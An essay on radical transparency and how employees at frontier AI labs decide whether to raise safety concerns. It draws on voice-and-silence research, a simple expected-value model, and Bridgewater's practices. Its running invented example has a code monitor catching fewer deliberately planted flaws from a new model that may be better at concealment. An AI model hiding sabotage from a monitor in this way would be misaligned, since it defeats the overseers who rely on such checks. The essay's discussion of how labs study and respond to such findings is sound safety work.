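# Radical transparency and safety dissent inside AI labs

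## What radical transparency and safety dissent mean

Radical transparency is a company policy of making nearly all information, deliberation and criticism visible to all staff. Its best-known advocate in business is Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, who described it in his book *Principles* (2017). Safety dissent, in an artificial intelligence (AI) company, is an employee's objection that one of the company's models, plans or decisions is unsafe. The practical question connecting the two is whether a company that lets its staff see almost everything is more likely to hear about a danger from them in time.

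In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company checks whether the company can still catch its models misbehaving. Her team instructs a model to slip hidden flaws into some of the code it writes. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the code and the model's written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The monitor caught 94 of 100 planted flaws with the previous model, but it catches only 71 of 100 with the new one, which the company plans to release in three weeks.

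She doesn't know what this means. The new model may be better at concealment, or it may just write down less of its reasoning, which leaves the monitor less to read. Or someone may have changed a setting. A proper rerun would take a week. Meanwhile she could mention the number to the colleague at the next desk, to her manager (who has promised the release date to other people), to the head of safety, or to an internal channel with two thousand readers. She could write to the board, a regulator or a journalist. She could also save the number in a spreadsheet and get on with her other work. Much safety dissent presumably starts like this, when someone sees a result that looks wrong but isn't sure it is.

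Her employer is a frontier AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Staff at such a lab can work with a model for weeks or months before the public gets it. They have the raw test results, the failed training runs and the early drafts of whatever safety report the lab later publishes. Most outside researchers have to wait for the release, and even then they learn about the model mainly by using it. Some labs also let outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, examine their models, records or safety practices, but the lab decides how much access they get. So for a while the researcher and a few colleagues may be the only people who could raise this concern. They aren't ideal witnesses, because each knows only part of the work, and their salaries, friendships and belief in the project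 all give them reasons to interpret a bad result favourably.

### Voice, silence, exit and leaks

The usual vocabulary for her options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain to a higher authority in the hope of changing things (voice). Hirschman used "voice" for everything from "faint grumbling to violent protest". Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and gives them a reason to try complaining first.

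In a lab, employee voice means raising a concern or suggestion with someone inside the organisation who could act on it, such as the head of safety, so complaining over lunch doesn't count. Exit means leaving the organisation, with or without a public explanation. Silence means knowingly withholding a concern, so a researcher who has no concern because they never ran the test isn't silent in this sense. A leak means passing confidential information to outsiders without authorisation or a legally protected route.

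One person can go through all four. The researcher might tell her manager, hear nothing back, keep quiet for two months, resign, and then send the file to a newspaper. Its readers would know about the last step and perhaps her resignation.

*Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits Hirschman with the first formal theory of voice, which covered only consumers in product markets, and credits Freeman and Medoff (1984) with applying it to employees, though people had by then been writing about employee voice for more than a century. The theory fits workplaces less well because an employee's relationship with an employer differs from a customer's with a firm, most of all in power, as *Hirschman and Voice* points out. Scholars widely accept that firms will generally try to respond when customers' preferences change, but there is much more dispute about whether employers and employees can deal with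 each other without conflict. A customer who complains about a dishwasher risks wasting some time, whereas a researcher at an AI lab depends on the people she is complaining to for her pay, her next project and the computing time to run it.

*All powerful voice?* argues that studies of schemes that encourage staff to speak up should routinely cover exit, loyalty and "neglect" as well as voice, because power underlies all four. Neglect, roughly a quiet withdrawal of effort, is the closest of these to silence, although a silent employee may be working as hard as ever. The advice is sound for AI labs, because a count of leaks alone can't show why they stopped. If a lab changes its rules and the leaks stop, staff may have begun taking their worries to managers who listen, or they may have stopped mentioning them to anyone.

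Whether an employee voices a concern or stays silent depends partly on two guesses. Perceived effect is how likely she thinks it is that raising the concern will change anything. Perceived penalty is how likely she thinks it is that raising it will harm her, and how badly. Psychological safety, a shared belief that team members won't be punished or humiliated for speaking up, directly affects perceived penalty. So does seeing or hearing about a colleague's punishment, which can create a chilling effect, in which employees who haven't been punished themselves stay silent.

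### Four practices under one name

A company that adopts radical transparency takes up several habits, each of which could exist without the others.

The most familiar form is wide access to information, where any employee can open other teams' documents, test results and discussion channels. The opposite is compartmentalisation, which limits information to employees who need it for their work. With wide access, the researcher can check whether another team's test of the same model shows a similar drop, and colleagues she doesn't know can come across her result.

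A second habit is keeping recordings of meetings and logs of who wrote, opened or said what. Many companies do some of this monitoring without sharing any of it with staff, and few people would call them radically transparent. *Making Transparency Transparent* (Bernstein, 2017), a review of management research on observation, cites a 2007 survey of 304 leading US companies. In that survey, 43 percent of the companies monitored email, and two-fifths of those employed people to read it.

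Open criticism among colleagues is a rule about conduct and requires no records. Under this rule, staff should tell the person responsible what they think is wrong with a piece of work, in front of others and regardless of that person's rank. The researcher, for example, might bring up the 71 at the release meeting, with the manager whose date it threatens present.

Finally, management makes its decisions and reasons visible by recording who decided to release a model, on what grounds and over which objections, in a record that staff can read. The researcher could learn from it who really makes the release decision and what happened the last time somebody brought that person a bad result. If the earlier objection led to a delay, she should raise her estimate of the effect of speaking up. If nobody replied, she should probably lower it.

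### Who is watching whom

These practices differ in who can observe whom. Visible decisions let a researcher see what the company is doing, while recording lets the company see what she is doing. Open criticism lets others hear her objections. Wide access does some of all three, since the rule that lets her read other people's drafts also lets them read hers.

Bernstein complains that management research has mostly taken the observer's side. He asks when watching employees improves their work, and when being watched improves one's own. These are logically the same question, but people tend to answer them differently because they like observing others more than being observed. He finds that scholars have followed the same tendency, discussing the first in terms of transparency and the second in terms of privacy.

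His review divides what people call transparency into four kinds. In monitoring, which is non-hierarchical, a system gathers information about an activity and makes it widely available so that colleagues can watch one another. (In the researcher's test, "monitoring" refers to watching a model.) Process visibility means showing the flow of work, as a restaurant with an open kitchen does. Surveillance is close, constant and comprehensive supervision by managers. Disclosure means making new or previously secret information known, and whoever holds the information is responsible for disclosing it.

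For each kind, Bernstein compares the benefits to the observer with the risks to the people observed. With monitoring, colleagues may misunderstand unfinished work or stop it too early. Process visibility can eliminate useful work that people had been doing out of sight. Surveillance signals distrust, and he warns that it may undermine employees' voice. Disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the information or interpret it correctly, and both become less likely as the information gets more complex. A fall from 94 to 71 on an internal test is complex information. If the researcher posts it to the channel with two thousand readers, each of them can reasonably assume that somebody more senior is already dealing with it.

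Bernstein draws these risks largely from research on productivity in settings such as factories, offices and trucking, and a factory worker hiding a shortcut is in a different position from a researcher with a warning. But the mechanism he proposes is general enough to apply to both. Observation gives the observer a more accurate picture of other people, which helps with both learning and control. It also makes those people more aware of the observer, and some respond by hiding things, which makes the picture less accurate. Whether managers end up knowing more or less depends on which effect is larger, and Bernstein thinks people are usually ingenious enough to get around even well-designed systems. People can also hide things without being deceitful. A researcher who knows that the whole company can read her notebook may keep a worrying number out of it until she is certain, and with three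 weeks to go that could be too late.

Bernstein also classifies information by whether it travels downward, from management to the front line, or upward. He then separates systems that force people to disclose information from those that let them choose. Speaking up and a meeting recording that managers can replay both send information upward, but speaking up is discretionary and the recording is enforced. In 2017 he suggested future research on whether enforced transparency, in either direction, makes employees speak up more or less. A lab considering radical transparency faces a very similar question.

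The practices are also worth examining one at a time because a company's overall transparency is hard to measure. Bernstein argues that measuring it properly would require dividing what people can see by everything they could in principle see, and in most organisations nobody knows the second quantity. Researchers therefore measure practices, which don't reliably produce the openness they are meant to create.

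The same practice can take different forms. A company can open a discussion to all staff while it is going on or only after the decision, and can ask for their consent to a recording or simply start one. The American Constitutional Convention of 1787 is an early example of delay. Its rules forbade members to publish anything said in the room without permission. James Madison withheld his notes from publication during his lifetime and believed that public debates would not have produced a constitution. Thomas Jefferson, who was in Paris, called the rule "so abominable a precedent". A company can also show or hide names. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but others don't, while an anonymous report hides the author even from the recipient.

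### Inside the company and outside it

All of this concerns what staff can see. Transparency towards the public is separate, although "radical transparency" has been used for both. In 2006 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, used the phrase for companies that open their product development to customers, and by 2008 people were using it to describe WikiLeaks. A lab could have either kind of openness without the other, for example by publishing long safety reports while telling most of its own employees little. The two may even conflict, since each additional person who can read a secret could leak it, which gives executives who fear leaks a reason to withhold documents from staff.

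A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. If the researcher sends her test result to a journalist without the company's permission or legal protection, she has leaked it. If she sends it to a regulator under a statute that bars her employer from punishing her, she has made a protected disclosure, even if the company didn't approve and her motives are the same. These protections vary by country, and whistleblower laws have often covered lawbreaking more clearly than dangers that no rule forbids. Her result may not be clearly covered, because a falling score on an internal test may well break no rule. Some legal systems also protect reports made to the employer, so a protected disclosure can be a form of employee voice.

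### The question

Which practices bring a concern early to someone who can act on it? "Early" means while the company can still change course without great difficulty. For the researcher, that is before the release, and preferably before her managers have made other plans that depend on the date. "Someone who can act" means a person with the authority to order a rerun of the test or delay the release, or at least someone with direct access to such a person. Her colleague at the next desk usually has neither. A journalist can embarrass the company into acting, but by then the concern has left the company and is probably late.

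For a safety concern to be acted on, a researcher has to come across a relevant number, recognise that it matters, decide that mentioning it is worth the risk and find the right person, who then has to do something about it. A practice can help with one of these steps and harm another. Wide access could help a great deal with the first step but do nothing for the last. A recording could stop a manager from later denying that the researcher raised the concern, but the prospect of being recorded could also keep her from raising it.

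The goal is also not to raise as many objections as possible, because managers who receive fifty trivial warnings a week may miss the serious one, and some warnings are mistaken. If the monitor caught fewer flaws only because somebody had changed a setting, the best outcome is that she mentions the 71 the day she sees it and a colleague finds the error that afternoon.

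## How employees decide whether to speak up

A researcher whose monitor now catches 71 planted flaws instead of 94 has to guess whether mentioning the drop will change anything and whether it will hurt her. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Amy Edmondson (1999) similarly proposed that people will probably admit an error if they believe that their team won't reject them and can use the information. The researcher may believe that speaking up would change something but also hurt her.

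### A simple model

Compared with saying nothing, speaking up is worth

pB − qC − e

Here p is the chance that raising the concern changes something, and B is the benefit if it does. The chance of a penalty is q, C is how bad that penalty would be for the employee, and e is the effort of raising the concern. Perceived effect is p, and perceived penalty covers both q and C. All five are the employee's own estimates, so she can be wrong about any of them.

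Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher counts a delay to the release as a gain of 100 points, damage to her career as a loss of 60 and the trouble of writing up her result as a loss of 3. She thinks speaking up has a 0.2 chance of delaying the release and a 0.2 chance of damaging her career. Speaking is then worth 20 − 12 − 3 = 5, so she speaks. Now suppose she first hears that a colleague who questioned an earlier release lost his place on a project. She raises her estimate of the chance of career damage to 0.35, which makes speaking worth 20 − 21 − 3 = −4, so she keeps the test result to herself even though it is as worrying as before. Then she learns that the company did postpone that earlier release because of what the colleague said. She raises her estimate of the chance of a delay to 0.4, which makes speaking worth 40 − 21 − 3 = 16, so she speaks even though she thinks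 the risk to her career is just as high.

B also has to consider that she might be mistaken. If she thinks there is an even chance that somebody merely changed a setting, the expected benefit falls from 100 to 50. With the original p and q, speaking is then worth 10 − 12 − 3 = −5. If she spent a week on a proper rerun and it confirmed the drop, the benefit would return to 100 and she would speak, but a third of the time before the release would be gone. This is probably a common reason employees raise concerns late. An employee who expects a penalty for a false alarm will wait until she is sure, so a company that wants early warnings has to keep q low for people who turn out to be wrong.

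Her p also falls if she expects someone else to raise the matter, because p measures only the difference her own speaking up would make.

### When leaving or going outside looks better

Besides speaking internally or staying silent, she could resign quietly for a job elsewhere or send the result to a regulator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that resigning is worth 2 points to her. She thinks going to the regulator has a 0.4 chance of delaying the release and a 0.5 chance of bringing a penalty of 70, and it would take an effort of 4, so it is worth 40 − 35 − 4 = 1. Speaking internally is her best choice at the start, when it is worth 5.

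Suppose the head of safety then ignores two warnings from other people, so the employee lowers her internal p to 0.1. Nobody has threatened her, and q is still 0.2.

| Option | Internal p = 0.2, B = 100 | Internal p = 0.1, B = 100 | Internal p = 0.1, B = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up internally | 5 | −5 | −4 |
| Resigning quietly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Going to a regulator | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Saying nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

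With B at 100, she resigns. If she is slightly more worried about the model and puts B at 110, she goes to the regulator. If her internal p had stayed at 0.2, she would have spoken up internally even with B at 110, because speaking up would have been worth 7.

The penalties stay fixed while pB grows with the stakes, so somebody who believes that a model could cause a catastrophe will mostly compare each route's chance of success and give less weight to the penalties she might face. A lab's promise not to punish her won't be enough to keep her concern inside the company unless she also believes that the internal route works.

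In practice people often combine these options. *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) followed 136 restaurants over two periods and found that the link between voice and departures depended on signs that managers were able and willing to make changes. Employees can also detach before they decide whether to speak up. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) studied 499 restaurant managers and treated an intention to leave as an influence on voice instead of an alternative to it. A researcher who has decided to leave may stop raising concerns months before she resigns.

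### What silent employees fear

People rarely do this arithmetic, but the reasons they give for staying silent correspond fairly well to its terms. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four could recall an important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Over a third mentioned the performance of a colleague or boss, and nearly as many mentioned problems with how the organisation worked. A man at a not-for-profit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

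The most common reason for staying silent, given by 30 percent of the interviewees, was fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Next came damage to relationships at 27.5 percent, futility at 25 percent, retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion at 22.5 percent, and harm to somebody else at 20 percent. These figures overlap because people could give several reasons. The order means little, since in a sample of 40 each reason differs from the next by only one person. Several of the most common reasons, including labels and damaged relationships, concern penalties that no manager has to impose.

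Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labeled a troublemaker can harm an employee. Coworkers interpret her questions as attempts to cause trouble, trust her less and leave her out of discussions, which makes it harder for her to get their cooperation. Her work then suffers, which seems to confirm the label. They acknowledge that this sequence is speculative, but it is plausible in an AI lab, where a researcher needs other people's code, data and computing time. A rule against firing people who raise concerns would do little to prevent it.

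Many employees had learned what not to say by watching or talking to colleagues. Of the 34 who had kept silent, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and were uneasy about raising it. One woman knew that a colleague had already raised the same issue with the boss and been rebuked, so she concluded that speaking up would achieve nothing and only make her look bad. In the model's terms, her colleague's experience led her to lower p and raise q.

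The interviewers compared these decisions to an expected-utility calculation but warned that the comparison leaves out emotion. Frightened people recall information that matches their fear and may therefore exaggerate the danger. So q is a biased measure of how a company treats dissenters. It could stay high long after the company has improved, particularly if employees know the old stories better than the new policy.

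### Teams that report more errors

The number of reports is easy to misread as a measure of whether people speak up. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership to have fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators working independently of her looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting potential as well as actual harm. Meanwhile, she surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, of whom 159 replied.

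Units that rated their nurse managers more highly had more detected errors. Detected errors had a correlation of .74 with both the manager's coaching and the quality of relationships in the unit, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely followed the error rates.

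Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Her best evidence comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of .79 with coaching. For errors that chart review also found, which staff couldn't keep quiet as easily, the correlation was .31 and not statistically significant. But the sample was only eight units, and she stresses that she can't separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed with her data. A direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of .55, in the expected direction, but it wasn't significant with so few units.

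An AI lab would face the same ambiguity. If reports to its safety team triple after it opens its documents to all staff, the models may have become more dangerous, or staff may have become more willing to report problems. To find out which, the lab would need something like the chart review, an independent search for problems that doesn't depend on staff reporting them. A low number of reports would be similarly hard to interpret.

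Willingness to speak up differed between small groups within the same hospitals. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that it was a property of work groups, typically of four to twenty people, and had much to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. One nurse in a punitive unit said her manager had made her feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Radical transparency is a company-wide policy, but its effect on a given researcher may depend heavily on her manager.

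### From error reports to psychological safety

In a 1999 study, Edmondson named the idea "team psychological safety" and measured it at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. On questionnaires, 427 people in 51 teams rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also rated how much their team engaged in what she calls learning behaviour, including asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Managers who received each team's work rated the team separately.

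Across the teams, psychological safety correlated with learning behaviour at .80 when members rated both, and at .60 when the outside managers rated the learning behaviour. The second correlation is still strong, but the gap suggests that asking the same people both questions inflated the first, since someone who likes her team will tend to rate it well on everything.

Edmondson's study also tested a belief closer to perceived effect (p), members' confidence that their team could achieve its goals. After she accounted for psychological safety, this confidence didn't help predict learning behaviour when members rated it, but it did when outside managers rated it. Confidence in a team isn't quite the same as perceived effect, though, because a researcher can think her team is excellent and still doubt that the person who decides on releases will listen to it.

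A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better idea of how strong these relationships usually are. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples of more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. After correction for measurement error, psychological safety had a correlation of .62 with individuals' learning behaviour, .52 with information sharing and .31 with voice, the last based on eight correlations and 4,758 people. People who feel safe tend to speak up more, but this correlation corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation in voice.

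Even that may be an overestimate, because only 13 percent of the correlations Frazier and colleagues collected took the two measurements from different sources. Effects were 27 percent larger when both measurements came from the same people at the same time than when they came from different sources at different times. Psychological safety had a correlation of .40 with subjective ratings of people's performance but only .07 with objective measures. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones for task performance and for the broader group of helpful behaviours that includes voice, which suggests that weak results were less likely to be published.

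Feeling safe doesn't always lead people to behave well, either. The same meta-analysis cites a study by Pearsall and Ellis in which teams with a strongly utilitarian outlook were more likely to cheat when their psychological safety was high. People who trust one another can be as comfortable proposing a bad idea as objecting to one. A close-knit release team might agree to leave the 71 out of the safety report.

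### Voice and silence have different causes

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) used a meta-analysis and a six-month panel study to test an assumption in much of the earlier research, that whatever increases voice must reduce silence. Across the studies, the correlation between voice and silence was −.15. It would have been close to −1 if they were simple opposites. How often an employee speaks up therefore gives almost no information about how much she is holding back.

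Voice and silence also have different predictors. Sherf and colleagues compared psychological safety with perceived impact across 162 papers. Perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28 percent. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85 percent and perceived impact for 11 percent. These percentages show the relative importance of the two factors, not how strongly they predict voice or silence. The evidence on silence is also thinner, with roughly 12,500 respondents against more than 50,000 for voice.

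One explanation for the difference between speaking up and staying silent comes from a theory in personality research that people have one system for pursuing rewards and another for avoiding threats. On this account, speaking up depends mostly on hope of success because it is an attempt to improve something, while withholding a concern depends mostly on fear because it is self-protection. In the panel study, speaking up and staying silent didn't predict people's later sense of impact or safety, which is evidence that the behavior doesn't cause those perceptions. There could still be a common cause, such as a good manager who makes people feel both safe and influential.

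This is compatible with the formula, in which p and q add up to one decision. For a single concern at a single moment, voice and silence are opposites, because the researcher either mentions the 71 or keeps it back. Over a year, however, she has dozens of concerns. She might raise thirty small ones, where C is low, and withhold the one that threatens her manager's release date. She would then score high on both voice and silence, and a lab that counted her messages would consider her one of its most outspoken employees.

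The formula is less helpful in explaining why perceived impact has so little to do with silence, since a fall in p should lead some people who would have spoken up to stay silent instead. Perhaps people who expect nothing to change stop looking for problems and so have less to withhold. A researcher who has given up may not bother to run the monitor test on the new model, and would then have no concern to raise or withhold. Sherf and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, a sense of futility could do serious harm that a survey of silence would miss.

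Futility may play a larger part in silence than the 11 percent that Sherf and colleagues attribute to perceived impact, since a quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned it. Researchers call silence "defensive" when employees are protecting themselves and "acquiescent" when they believe there is no point in speaking up. Knoll and colleagues (2021) validated a questionnaire that measures these two motives separately, along with selfish silence and silence for other people's sake, using answers from 8,222 people in 33 countries. A lab that surveyed its employees only on how often they withhold concerns couldn't distinguish these motives, so it wouldn't know whether to work on its protections or on its responsiveness.

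The average figures for voice may also understate how much psychological safety matters for warnings, because most measures of voice include suggestions for improvement as well as objections. In a review of the field, *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison (2014) noted that Liang and colleagues found psychological safety to be more closely linked to pointing out problems than to making suggestions. Sherf and colleagues reply that reporting a problem is still an approach behaviour, because the person takes a risk to protect the group, and their data support them. But safety dissent consists almost entirely of pointing out problems, usually ones in which a colleague has a stake. A lab would be rash to neglect fear just because its employees think they have influence.

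Sherf and colleagues found that burnout was much more strongly associated with silence than with a lack of voice. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 84 studies with 34,975 participants and found a correlation of .36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less voice. When the two were analyzed separately, silence again had the stronger association with burnout. This supports treating silence as distinct from a lack of voice. It leaves open whether perceived effect and perceived penalty have the separate roles that the 2021 paper gives them, and it can't establish whether silence leads to burnout or results from it.

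If speaking up and withholding concerns do have separate causes, a lab needs two kinds of measures. Visible action on earlier concerns should lead employees to speak up more, and protection from punishment should lead them to withhold less, but neither measure can be relied on to have the other's effect. Giving every employee access to every document might have neither effect, unless the documents show that somebody listened to earlier concerns.

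### What managers can change

Managers influence both guesses because they receive most concerns and hand out rewards and penalties. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a restaurant chain, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. They compared managerial openness with transformational leadership, a style that relies on an inspiring vision. Both were associated with more speaking up in the first study, but only openness was in the second, which controlled for how much the shift managers had spoken up earlier. Psychological safety accounted for part of the relationship between openness and speaking up in the first study and all of it in the second.

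"Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice: Is the Door Really Open?" distinguishes a manager who announces an open-door policy from one whose behaviour invites people to speak up. The effects were small, with leadership explaining an additional 6 percent of the variation in how much employees spoke up in the paper's first study and 2 percent in the second. The first study relied entirely on employees' own answers.

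Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran an experiment and surveyed healthcare workers and employees across many industries. They found that feeling powerless was an important cause of silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was much weaker among employees who thought their supervisor was open to input. A junior researcher may feel powerless because of her rank. Her manager can't easily change that, but can show openness to input by asking her what a safety test showed.

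Institutions outside the team also affect whether employees speak up. Huang, Wilkinson and Barry (2023), in *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence*, argue that psychologists tend to overlook arrangements such as unions and collective bargaining, which can protect employees and make voice more effective. In a lab, the equivalent might be a safety committee with the power to delay a release. An employee who distrusts her manager could still think speaking up is likely to work if she could take her result to such a committee.

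### Well-paid researchers and rare disasters

Restaurant staff, nurses and furniture makers differ from AI researchers in ways that could change these results. Detert and Burris suspected that the effects they found were near the lower limit, because a waiter who dislikes the manager can take the same skills to "the store down the street". They expected openness to matter more where people can't change jobs so easily. A leading AI researcher is like the waiter in some respects, since rival labs would hire her. But unvested shares, unfinished projects and access to unreleased models may keep her from leaving.

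Good outside offers have two opposing effects in the model. They lower C, because losing the job hurts less, and they raise the value of leaving. In the original case, speaking up is worth 5 and resigning is worth 2. If a standing job offer halves C to 30, speaking up is worth 20 − 6 − 3 = 11. But if the same offer raises the value of resigning to 15, the employee still leaves. High pay and strong demand for researchers could therefore make a lab's staff more willing to speak up or more likely to leave, and studies of restaurants can't show which.

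Catastrophic risk is even further from what these researchers measured. *I Speak Up Because You Care* (Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2023) pooled 50 independent samples from research on voice about workplace hazards. But workplace safety usually concerns recognisable injuries and accidents that are common enough to count. A researcher worried about a model's hidden behaviour may be warning of something that has never happened, and if the company delays the release and nothing goes wrong, people may never know whether she was right. This makes both B and p much harder to estimate than they are for a nurse who has found the wrong drug in a drip.

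The methods are another weakness. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 217 studies, all of which relied on self-reports rather than observed behaviour. Respondents mostly rate, at a particular moment, how safe they generally feel or how often they speak up. Frazier and colleagues cite one study in which employees' ratings of psychological safety six weeks apart had a correlation of only .27. Even if a lab's annual staff survey found in March that everyone felt safe, that would be little help in predicting what a researcher will do with a particular result in the three weeks before a release.

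## What happened at Bridgewater and other highly open companies

For decades, Bridgewater Associates followed roughly the same combination of practices across the whole company: wide access, recording, open criticism and visible decisions. Employee surveys can't show what happens when a company adopts all four together. Ray Dalio founded the hedge fund in his apartment in 1975, and according to Business Insider's *Like 'reality television'* it grew to manage $150 billion with 1,700 employees in Westport, Connecticut.

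The system began with a bad prediction. In his 2017 TED talk, *How to Build a Company Where the Best Ideas Win*, Dalio recalls being certain in 1982 that a debt crisis would drag down the American economy and stock market. Both went up instead. He lost so much money that he let almost all his staff go and borrowed $4,000 from his father. Afterwards he looked for smart people who would disagree with him, and he decided they would need to say what they really believed and see everything.

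### The tools

Employees recorded most of their meetings, and any colleague could listen to the recordings. Anyone who discussed an absent colleague was supposed to send that person the recording. Staff also spent at least an hour a week on training lessons made from the tapes, answering questions about what they had observed. Dalio wanted people to judge a discussion for themselves instead of relying on someone else's account. In principle, an employee with an objection could find out how managers had treated the last person who raised one, but she would first have to find the right tape. HRM's *Radical transparency at work* questions whether busy people would sift through many recordings.

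Bridgewater employees recorded problems in an issue log, which Dalio describes in *Principles* as the firm's primary tool for recording mistakes and passing them to people who could solve them. He made the log mandatory, and in the book he tells managers to penalise people who cover up mistakes. This changes the simple model of speaking up, in which silence was worth 0. Suppose the researcher with the falling test score thinks there is a 0.2 chance that somebody will discover she withheld it, and counts the penalty as 40 points. Silence is now worth −8. After hearing about her colleague's lost project, she valued speaking up at −4 and kept quiet, but −4 is better than −8, so under this rule she would log the result. She could also avoid both penalties by never running the test, because she would then have no result to report or hide.

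In meetings, employees used an app called the Dot Collector to rate one another from 1 to 10 on qualities such as open-mindedness. The ratings, called "dots", appeared on a shared screen during the discussion. A week after the 2016 US election, a 24-year-old researcher just out of college gave Dalio a 3 for his balance of open-mindedness and assertiveness. Dalio thought seeing all the dots together made people treat their own opinion as one of many and ask how they knew it was right. A dot could also draw out someone who was holding back. The Profile's *Bridgewater Co-CEO Mark Bertolini on the Value of 'Radical Transparency'* describes Bertolini's first board meeting, where he stayed silent during a discussion of conflicts of interest until a colleague sent him a 4 and the message "You know more about this than all of us put together. Open your mouth."

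Software combined each employee's dots into a "baseball card", named after the collectable cards that list a player's statistics. The magazine Financial Advisor put the total at about 3 million dots, or 2,000 per employee, covering around 75 attributes. Anyone could look at anyone else's card. The cards were meant to show whose judgement to trust on which subject and who suited which job. In *Principles*, Dalio writes that another aim of his tools is to help managers sort people out of the company.

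The ratings fed into "believability", which determined how much each person's vote counted. In an invented example, ten people vote on whether to delay a new model. Seven of them, including the researcher, want a delay and have a weight of 1 each. The other three have overseen many successful releases and have a weight of 3 each. The majority wants a delay, but the weighted vote favours release by 9 to 7. Dalio showed his TED audience a real vote in which the weighting reversed the majority's answer. The same method could also help a lone expert outvote colleagues who know less.

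An employee who still disagreed could turn to another app. Principles' *Dispute Resolver* explains that the app guided both sides through a series of questions and found believable people to help decide whether the matter deserved the attention of more senior managers. Dalio warns that without such a system, the more powerful person could pull rank. On paper, a Bridgewater employee had a way to take a problem to somebody who could act on it, which is more than many companies offer, but people with good ratings controlled part of the process.

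### Praise and complaints

Dalio's best-known example of radical transparency is an email in which an employee, Jim Haskel, gave him a "D-" for a disorganised performance in a meeting. Dalio let the whole company read it. Employees who saw that Haskel had criticised the founder without suffering for it could reasonably expect a smaller penalty for doing the same. But a founder loses little by admitting poor preparation, and an objection that would cost him a large trade would be a harder test of his openness.

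Robert Kegan and Lisa Lahey, who study adult development at Harvard, made the fullest academic case for the culture. *The Deliberately Developmental Organization*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes a new kind of company that builds personal growth into everyone's daily work instead of reserving coaching for a few. Their book *An Everyone Culture* (2016) examines three such companies, including Bridgewater. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, these companies share the belief that a company will thrive only if every one of its employees does. On this view, open criticism frees people from the work of hiding their weaknesses. Edmondson also uses Bridgewater as an example of extreme candour in *The Fearless Organization* (2018).

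Some employees did come to value harsh criticism. In LEADERS's *Bridgewater Associates*, an oral history from 2021, Karen Karniol-Tambour recalls presenting her work six months after leaving university. Dalio told her that if she kept thinking she knew it all, she would never succeed in life. She expected to lose her job. Fifteen years later she was grateful for the bluntness, and in 2023 she became one of the firm's three chief investment officers. But an oral history of the firm's leadership would not have included her if she had quit that week, and she might then have told the story differently.

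The ratings covered even small matters. Daria Rose, a former intern, said a friend lost marks because somebody saw her put a plastic bottle in the wrong bin (Fortune, 2024). In *The Fund* (2023), the journalist Rob Copeland describes a dysfunctional firm that turned to ever smaller problems as it grew. He also writes that in 2018 Nir Bar Dea, now the chief executive, demanded that an employee give the dates she had sex with a colleague. The firm denied this, but a person familiar with the incident confirmed to Burton (2023), in *A prior office romance disrupted the first year on the job*, that Bar Dea had questioned the employee about the relationship.

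The most serious public dispute came in 2016, when an employee's sexual harassment complaint described Bridgewater as a "cauldron of fear and intimidation" (Shen 2016, *Sexual Harassment Suit Calls World's Largest Hedge Fund a "Cauldron of Fear"*). The *New York Times* drew on complaints to state and federal agencies and interviews with seven former employees. It reported constant surveillance and a training video, which the firm had stopped showing by then, in which a manager broke down in tears while Dalio and other executives confronted her.

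Bridgewater called the story a distortion. In its full reply, which Shen (2016) published in *Read the World Largest Hedge Fund's Response to Claims of Harassment*, the firm argued that it was well known for giving employees the right to speak up, and defended the tapes on the grounds that "bad things happen behind closed doors". But it also pointed to an anonymous complaint line for sensitive matters and a confidential employee relations team outside the management chain, so even Bridgewater didn't expect employees to raise everything in the open.

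The reply also cited an anonymous survey in which employees gave an average score of 4.4 out of 5 to the statement that the firm's culture and principles were key to its success. This result does little to rebut the charge of intimidation, because employees who felt intimidated could still believe the culture helped the firm succeed.

### Open inside, closed outside

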